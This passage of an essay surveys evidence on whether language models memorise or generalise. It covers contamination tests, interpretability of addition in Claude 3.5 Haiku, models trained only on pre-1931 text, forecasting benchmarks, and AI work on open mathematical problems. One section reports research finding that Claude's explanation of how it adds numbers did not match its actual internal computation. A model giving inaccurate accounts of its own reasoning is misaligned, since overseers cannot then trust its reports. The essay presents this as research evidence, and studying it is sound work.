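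Carrying works equally well for common and rare numbers, so a model that had learned it and read every number correctly shouldn't show the first effect. But the model may misread rare numbers, because their tokens get fewer updates in training and may end up represented imprecisely. It could then apply the right rule to the wrong number. Answers that narrowly miss would support this explanation, while wild guesses would suggest the model hasn't learned a rule at all.

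More recently, Sindlinger and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia, counting a fact as correct only if the model chose the right answer under three different wordings. The model met this standard for 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. Their totals imply a rate of about 8% for the remaining 4,510. Part of this gap may arise because the facts in the first group are easier, since the original GPT-2, trained on other web pages, also did better on them.

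Removing the supporting sentences separates how often a fact appears from how difficult it is. Doing so reduced accuracy on the 3,221 facts surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some nicknames and unusual spellings, and a model can also guess well from other clues, such as an Italian birthplace from the name Giuseppe Rossi. Removing sentences could even help, as when a model without the sentences about Warsaw stopped confusing it with Prague and correctly named the Czech capital.

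Sindlinger and colleagues cite other retraining studies with mixed results. Removing or anonymising names hinders models from learning facts, but how often two names appear together doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns. Gan and colleagues describe work that found the strongest signs of memorisation on factual questions, and these signs were stronger in larger models. The same work found more novel output in translation and reasoning. This agrees with the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found using a different method.

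### A prior-aware measure of memorisation

If a model completes a passage from its training data word for word, it may have memorized that passage, or the ending may be a phrase that often appears elsewhere. After "The murder was committed by", a model might write "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training a second model without the passage, but this takes too much computation to do for many passages.

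Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper measure that needs no retraining. They divide the probability of an ending after its own prompt by its average probability after other prompts drawn at random from the corpus:

score = P(ending | its prompt) / average of P(ending | other prompts).

Suppose two endings each have a probability of 0.2 after their own prompts. After four other prompts, the first has probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, which average 0.05. Its score is 0.2 divided by 0.05, or 4. The second ending averages 0.0001, so its score is 2,000. With a threshold of 100, only the second would count as memorised. In practice, the researchers used 5,000 other prompts and set the threshold separately for each model, using endings known to be easy to predict.

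They tested the measure on the LLaMA and OPT families of models. For the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an older measure had labelled as memorised failed the new test. About 40% failed even in a collection of passages that each appear only once in the corpus. As a check, the researchers trained small models with and without 50 passages, and the new score correlated with the effect of removing a passage at 0.71.

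But the measure doesn't distinguish recalling an answer from working it out with a rule. A model that adds perfectly might give "605" a probability of 0.95 after "347 + 258 =" and an average of 0.001 after other prompts. The score would be 950, as if the model had memorised the sum. Yet "United States of America" can get a low score because it is so well memorised that the model gives it a high probability in many contexts. The measure finds endings that depend on a specific prompt, which is useful for questions of privacy and copyright.

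### Tests for contamination

Contamination is harder to detect when the training data contains altered versions of test questions rather than exact copies. Gan and colleagues cite experiments in which training on altered or incomplete versions raised scores almost as much as training on the originals. A search for matching strings of words misses many paraphrases, translations and discussions of the same problem.

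Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied several tests to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

- **Web search.** They looked for the wording of 513 questions online, together with the correct answer, and found both for 13.8%. This shows that a developer could have collected those questions, but not that any of the models had trained on them.
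- **Missing words.** They hid a wrong option or a word in the question and asked the models to restore it. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.
- **New wording.** They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with a paraphrase, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it.

The second result is much less alarming than it looks, because a model could restore some of the missing text without having seen it before. Reddy and Karmakar assume that this would almost never happen, but anyone who knows some biology can complete "Photosynthesis takes place in the ____ of plant cells". Similarly, if three of the options are "true, true", "false, false" and "true, false", the fourth is obviously "false, true". To allow for such guesses, testers could hide words in newly written questions of the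 same type and see how much better the models do on the old ones.

DeepSeek-R1 restored no hidden text exactly but partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options. It answered only 29.2% of the original exam questions correctly, far fewer than smaller models did. The researchers' software more likely failed to extract the model's answers properly than found what they call a distinctive form of memorisation.

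The fall in accuracy with new wording is easier to interpret, though a paraphrase can also make a question harder or less clear. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. The drop in accuracy reached 19.8 points for indirectly worded law questions, which may need an extra step to identify the case or rule. The test also would not detect an answer that a model had learned from the exam well enough to give under any wording.

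Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results, can make memorisation harder to detect because it can erase the unusually high probabilities that many tests rely on. Gan and colleagues describe a newer test, Self-Critique, which prompts a model for a second, different response and compares the model's uncertainty at each token in the two responses. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be relying on a memorised solution. A reliable general method might also produce similar patterns, so researchers need to check the result against new problems.

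### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The other approach examines the model's internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the model's own, and the researchers traced which features contributed to the answer.

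They found two main paths for adding 36 and 59. One estimates the total, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, so the first path can be quite rough for sums of two-digit numbers. But to add two five-digit numbers with a total of about 60,000, the estimate would need an error below 0.01%. So the method is a heuristic that could be right for every two-digit sum and still fail on longer ones, unless the model repeats something like it for each group of digits.

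The model also uses the last-digit path when the text contains no addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. If a journal's first yearly volume came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1995, and finding that year means adding 36 to 1959. This reuse is good evidence that the model has learned something about numbers and not just about the layout of sums.

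When asked how it got 95, Claude described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in their trace. The explanation probably comes from documents about how people add, while the answer comes from a method that training produced without anyone describing it. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence about which of the four hypotheses is true.

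The trace is also incomplete. The substitute network doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and the method doesn't explain why attention moves particular information from one position to another. Anthropic's researchers said they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clear explanation of 36 + 59 may not be typical.

### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm?

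Nikankin and colleagues had similar findings in Llama 3 8B, although their "bag of heuristics" account seems to conflict with a description of two organised paths. They found some units that favour a range of answers and others that respond to patterns such as a number's remainder after division.

Rough rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours those ending in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. No single rule gives the whole answer, although the second gives its last digit.

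The two descriptions differ partly in scale. Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual units, each with a small effect, while Anthropic grouped features that do similar jobs. A large group of units that respond most strongly to different ranges could together form the path that estimates size. The model's errors could help distinguish the two descriptions. If the model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, most wrong answers should be off by a multiple of 10. If it relies on a loose collection of rules, errors should be most common where few rules apply, and the last digit should sometimes be wrong.

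Neither account involves carrying from right to left, but a law doesn't have to follow the school method. Small networks, for example, learned modular addition by turning around a circle. A method that works only for a limited range of sums would count against a law. Researchers would need to follow the same paths in longer sums, because an explanation of one two-digit sum can't show where the method stops working.

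### Internal maps of place and time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined whether Llama 2 models contain information about geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For places around the world, the largest model's probe reached an R² of about 0.91. They also read dates from this activity, such as when historical figures died and when films and books came out.

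The R² could be high even if the map is coarse. Suppose that places around the world typically lie 5,000 km from the average position, but only 1,000 km from the centre of their own country. A probe that identified only a place's country would reach an R² of 1 − (1,000/5,000)², or 0.96. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much worse within New York City, and they also did worse on countries left out of training, though still better than chance. The models therefore seem to have some general record of position, but part of the score probably comes from grouping places by country.

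A model could learn such a map from text alone, because writers tend to mention nearby places together. The map would still be more than a pattern in text if the model used it to answer questions about distance or direction that no document addresses.

A common objection is that a probe can read information that the model never uses. A model might encode Ankara's position as a by-product of predicting which words appear near its name, but not use that position to answer questions about the city. The experiment with coded cities gives a reason to take this objection seriously, because GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul. If the model had a good map of Turkey, it didn't use that map reliably.

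Editing the map would be a better test, as it was for Othello-GPT's board. Researchers could change Paris's position in the map to Madrid's, then ask for the distance from Paris to Rome and the language spoken in Paris. If the model uses the map for geography, the distance should change from about 1,100 km to about 1,360 km, while the language should stay French. If both answers changed to fit Madrid, the edit probably replaced Paris with Madrid instead of moving it. If neither changed, either the model gets its answers from elsewhere or the edit missed other copies of the same information.

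### From documents to internal features

The two approaches could also be combined. Influence functions usually measure a document's effect on the probability of a whole answer, which depends on wording and layout as well as calculation. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kowal and colleagues instead measured the effect on a chosen concept inside the model, and found the relevant examples more directly.

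For addition, researchers could ask which training documents strengthen the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. If they were mostly copies of 36 + 59 = 95, the feature would look like part of a stored answer. If they included prices, ages and journal volumes with many different numbers, the model would probably have learned one piece of arithmetic from all of them. Researchers could then train a small model without those documents and check whether it still developed the feature, because ranking documents by influence alone can miss influence that thousands of them share.

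## Answers that no training document contained

A corpus that ends in 1930 can't contain the result of the 1936 American election. Researchers can therefore rule out recall by asking questions that nobody could answer when training ended, or whose answers the test's organisers have kept secret. A model that does better than chance on such questions must have inferred something, unless it got the answers some other way.

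The training data can contain the answer to a question about the future. The total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 has not happened yet, but astronomers published its date long ago, so a model can recall it. Even when the answer is missing, the training data may contain a similar case. Someone who always predicts that a sitting president will be re-elected will often be right without knowing anything about the campaign, and a new mathematical problem may need the same proof as an old one. A test whose answers were in no training document therefore doesn't rule out recall of a similar case. The test also fails if later text gets into the training data, or if the model gets the answer from the prompt or a web search.

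### Models trained on old text

One way to create many such questions is to train a model only on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, University of Zurich) describes a similar project, Ranke-4B. The Ranke models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of this kind.

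The Zurich team wants to study how people in the past reasoned about a future they didn't know. A historian writing about the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed. Göttlich and colleagues argue that knowledge of later events also influences an ordinary language model's answers, even when the prompt tells it to ignore them. They say their models reproduce a period's beliefs and uncertainties more reliably.

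To test how well talkie predicted later history, Levine and colleagues calculated how many bits it needed per byte of text for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The number rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, and also found a rise around the cutoff. Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern text, showed no such rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, explains that researchers should compare any rise with the results of a control model like this. Descriptions of recent events might contain rarer names, for instance, and so need more bits in every model.

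These curves show that the models have less knowledge of later events, but not that they predicted any. Answers to direct questions are more revealing, though only anecdotal. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The first answer isn't necessarily bad reasoning, because an event that seems unlikely on the available evidence can still happen. Many forecasts would be needed to tell whether the model's probabilities were sensible. The second answer looks more like a description of the world in the training corpus, with the date changed to 2026.

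A model trained on old text can also do well on a modern test without predicting anything that came later. On the easier part of a collection of school science questions published in 2018, talkie scored 55.8%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019 that was trained on web pages. Talkie's old training text is very unlikely to have contained the questions, but it probably contained many of the facts needed to answer them.

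Luo and colleagues found that wording strongly affects such scores. They used a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that needed modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the rest in old-fashioned prose, turning "baking cookies" into "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Rewriting may have made the scenes slightly easier or harder, but that alone can't move the two scores in opposite directions. Both models therefore rely partly on familiar wording to predict what happens in everyday scenes.

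### Relativity and Python

Levine and colleagues suggest asking models trained on old text for inventions and discoveries that came after their cutoffs, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's paper on computing machines of 1936 and Carlson's photocopying patent of 1942. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model called *gpt1905 d34* already exists for a related test. Its model card describes a network with 3.29 billion parameters, whose training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

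Such a test would need careful prompts. Asking "Could the speed of light be the same for every observer?" would give away one of Einstein's two starting assumptions. The corpus might also contain a near-answer, since Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, with a different interpretation. A model that produced the equations could be recalling them. It would be better evidence of discovery if the model dropped the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and explained why the equations still hold.

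Programming gives a cleaner test, because nobody had written Python or built a digital computer by 1930. Levine and colleagues gave the models randomly chosen Python functions as examples in the prompt, asked for a new function, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on web data, though they slowly improved with size. All their correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to an example.

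In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "y" becomes "d". The model had to write the decoding function, and did so correctly by copying the encoding function and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

That may be right, since old books contain both the idea of decoding and the fact that subtraction undoes addition. But a success within a hundred attempts could easily be luck. A model that makes the right change only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of making it at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A harder function would be more informative. If the encoding doubled a number and then added 5, the decoder would have to subtract 5 before halving, so swapping each operation for its opposite without reversing the order would give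 the wrong answer.

### How later text leaks in

All of these tests assume that the corpus ends when its builders think it does. Talkie's corpus should contain nothing about 1936, but the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in that year and listed some of his laws, with wrong dates for two. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany also got into the 13-billion-parameter version. Levine and colleagues explain that a modern document can carry the wrong date, and that an old book can have a modern introduction or footnotes.

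Luo and colleagues measured leakage with 1,744 questions, each of which described a historical event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. A modern model graded the answers. Under the strict standard, both the year and some further information had to be right. The relaxed standard ignored the year.

| Model after instruction tuning | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
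|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM got about one later event right out of 1,168, and the other two got none.

The last column probably understates how much later text was in the models' training data, because the models fail to recall most of what that data contains about earlier events. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its corpus would cover about 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3). The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall, or lower, since a model can sometimes add correct information by guessing from the description.

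Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from volumes of long-running serials. These volumes leaked into the training data because the library catalogue sometimes gave the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for a text from before 1913. Dating each volume by the latest year it could have appeared would catch such cases.

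Modern information can also leak in when developers teach a model to answer questions. Even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff could then come from a modern account of it. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this makes its behaviour less true to its period. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

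### Forecasts made before the outcome

The news is the simplest source of unanswered questions for current models. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, points out that this removes the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the others from databases of figures such as share prices.

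The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025) reported 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5, and one who always gave it 72% would score slightly better than the superforecasters.

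In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it estimates how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a comparison with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

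Contests in which people answer the same questions avoid this problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). A little over a year earlier, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

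The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. But they use current news, so their accuracy doesn't mean that their language models have learned laws of politics or economics from text. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

Suppose, for example, that governments lose 20% of votes of no confidence, and that reports of a split in the ruling party are four times as common before votes the government loses as before votes it survives. The odds of a fall start at 1 to 4, and a report of a split raises them to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The forecaster needs a past frequency, a news report and a general rule for combining them, but no theory of why parties split.

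Models do much worse without a search engine. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models this way on prediction-market questions that closed after the models' training ended, and the best barely beat a method that always predicts the average frequency of "yes". This is weak evidence against learned laws, because a political scientist who had read no news for a year would also struggle to say which bill will pass next week. The study also didn't compare the models with human experts.

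ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, so the prompt can contain part of the answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the judgement of the people who set the price.

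Conditional questions would reveal more about laws than ordinary forecasting questions like "Will this party win?" Answering "If this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?" requires judging how one event bears on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected the gap to shrink gradually, and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast needn't identify a cause, just as Kepler's ellipses described the planets' orbits without the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. For example, the same slump could help a party into office and cause the crash.

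### Forecasts of the past

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. If the model's training data includes documents written after those events, a correct forecast may be hindsight. Economists call this lookahead bias. Suppose a model receives Britain's economic figures up to the end of 2019 and forecasts a deep recession for 2020. Nothing in the figures implies a pandemic, so the forecast is good evidence that the model learned about the pandemic in training.

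In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) ask whether one can trust language models' accuracy on economic data from their training period. As a simple check, an experimenter could relabel the 2019 figures as 2014 figures and ask a model to forecast the following year. A model that uses only the figures should give the same forecast under either date. If it forecasts a recession under the true date but not the false one, it was responding to the date.

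Another check for leakage looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) subtracts the scores of control forecasts from the model's scores on the same questions, so that a run of easy questions doesn't distort the result, and then compares the 90 days before the cutoff with the 90 days after. If a model beats the controls by 0.05 before its cutoff and by 0.01 afterwards, the measured leakage is 0.04. Some controls are forecasts that older models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain hindsight.

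The method needs many questions. In one comparison with only 39 questions before the boundary, the estimated jump was 0.031, with a confidence interval from −0.019 to 0.328, which is compatible with either no leakage or a great deal of it.

Researchers can also exclude in advance any question whose answer the model may have seen in training. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a system that replays old questions with a restricted search engine. It accepts a question only if the simulated forecast date falls after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the outcome. According to the paper, the resulting score measures the model and the search system together. Other researchers train a separate model for each year, using only text available by then. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions one such series, ChronoGPT, which covers every year from 1999 to 2024.

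These precautions matter because several claims that AI had overtaken superforecasters rested on old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, does not treat them as conclusive and notes that many of the papers report their own problems with leaked information. Vivalt's study of economic trials is better evidence because she used only papers whose results appeared after each model's cutoff.

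A model can also benefit from vague hindsight. It may not recall last year's exact inflation figure but still recall that inflation was high, which would improve its "forecast" without an exact match to any document. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tests models separately on recall and forecasting, then relates the two scores. Its forecast questions close at least 19 months after the models' stated cutoffs.

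### Games without instructions

Unfamiliar test problems can come from invented worlds as well as from future events. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test games hidden. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do and how to win. According to the foundation, the best score of a leading model was 0.50% when it released the games in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a comparison that used the same standard software to connect each model to the games. This may no longer be the record, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes.

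The answers to these games are not in any corpus, but the result is mainly evidence about learning during play. For example, a game might have a red square that slides when the player presses a key and stops only at a wall. After two or three presses, a good player will guess the rule from how the square moved and can then use it to plan a route. A model that does this well has shown that it can find and apply a rule within one session, which is different from having learned the laws of motion from books.

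The corpus may still help by supplying expectations. Someone who has read about many games will try a key on a door before trying it on a wall. Designers could measure this help with pairs of games that differ only in whether they follow such expectations. For example, keys could open doors in one game and lock them in the other. A model that relied on what it had read would need more moves in the reversed game, while one that relied only on observation would need about the same number in both. Developers may also have rewarded the model for winning other games, which could have taught it some of the same expectations.

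### Open problems in mathematics

The answer to an unsolved mathematical problem should not be in the training data either, and mathematicians can check a proposed proof. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others, after an average of about three hours of heavy computation per problem.

If the proofs are correct, neither word-for-word recall nor patterns in wording can easily explain them. Each step of a proof has to follow from the earlier ones, and text that only sounds like mathematics will contain a gap. Recall of similar work is harder to rule out. Someone may already have solved a supposedly open problem in an obscure paper, and a new theorem may need only a known method that nobody had tried on it. Finding that the method fits still takes mathematical skill, but less than inventing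 one.

The count also depends on how many attempts a system makes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on any of 500 problems, one attempt at each would solve about 10, while fifty attempts at each would solve about 318 (500 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰)). Results under a fixed budget per problem therefore better measure how reliably a system can do mathematics, while the total ever solved shows what it can solve with enough attempts and a way to recognise success. An average of three hours isn't a fixed budget per problem, because a few hard ones could have taken far longer.

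When a person and a model work together, a correct proof doesn't show who supplied the main idea. *The Wire* reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On the same day, mathematicians working without AI announced a proof of a more general statement. Other mathematicians will need time to check both. If both hold up, the coincidence might mean that most of the necessary ideas were already in print. One would have to read the conversations that led to the first proof to find out what Claude contributed.

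### An answer that arrives in the prompt

The same difficulty is central to a dispute in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had already been studying the system and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the answer could have come from people even if no training document contained it.

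A prompt can supply all or part of an answer. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate enzymes and a researcher's prompt narrows them down to ten. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the prompt has supplied about 6.6 of them. If the model then picks the right enzyme, it has contributed about a third of the information, much less than an announcement of the final result would suggest.

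Investigators could separate the contributions by checking the dated conversations for when each part of the finding first appeared and who wrote it. They could then repeatedly give the same version of Claude the raw biological data without the group's messages and count how often it found the enzyme system. Success would show that the model could have made the discovery from the data, even if it had help the first time. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the missing messages might have contained ordinary guidance, such as which experiment to look at, as well as the finding itself.
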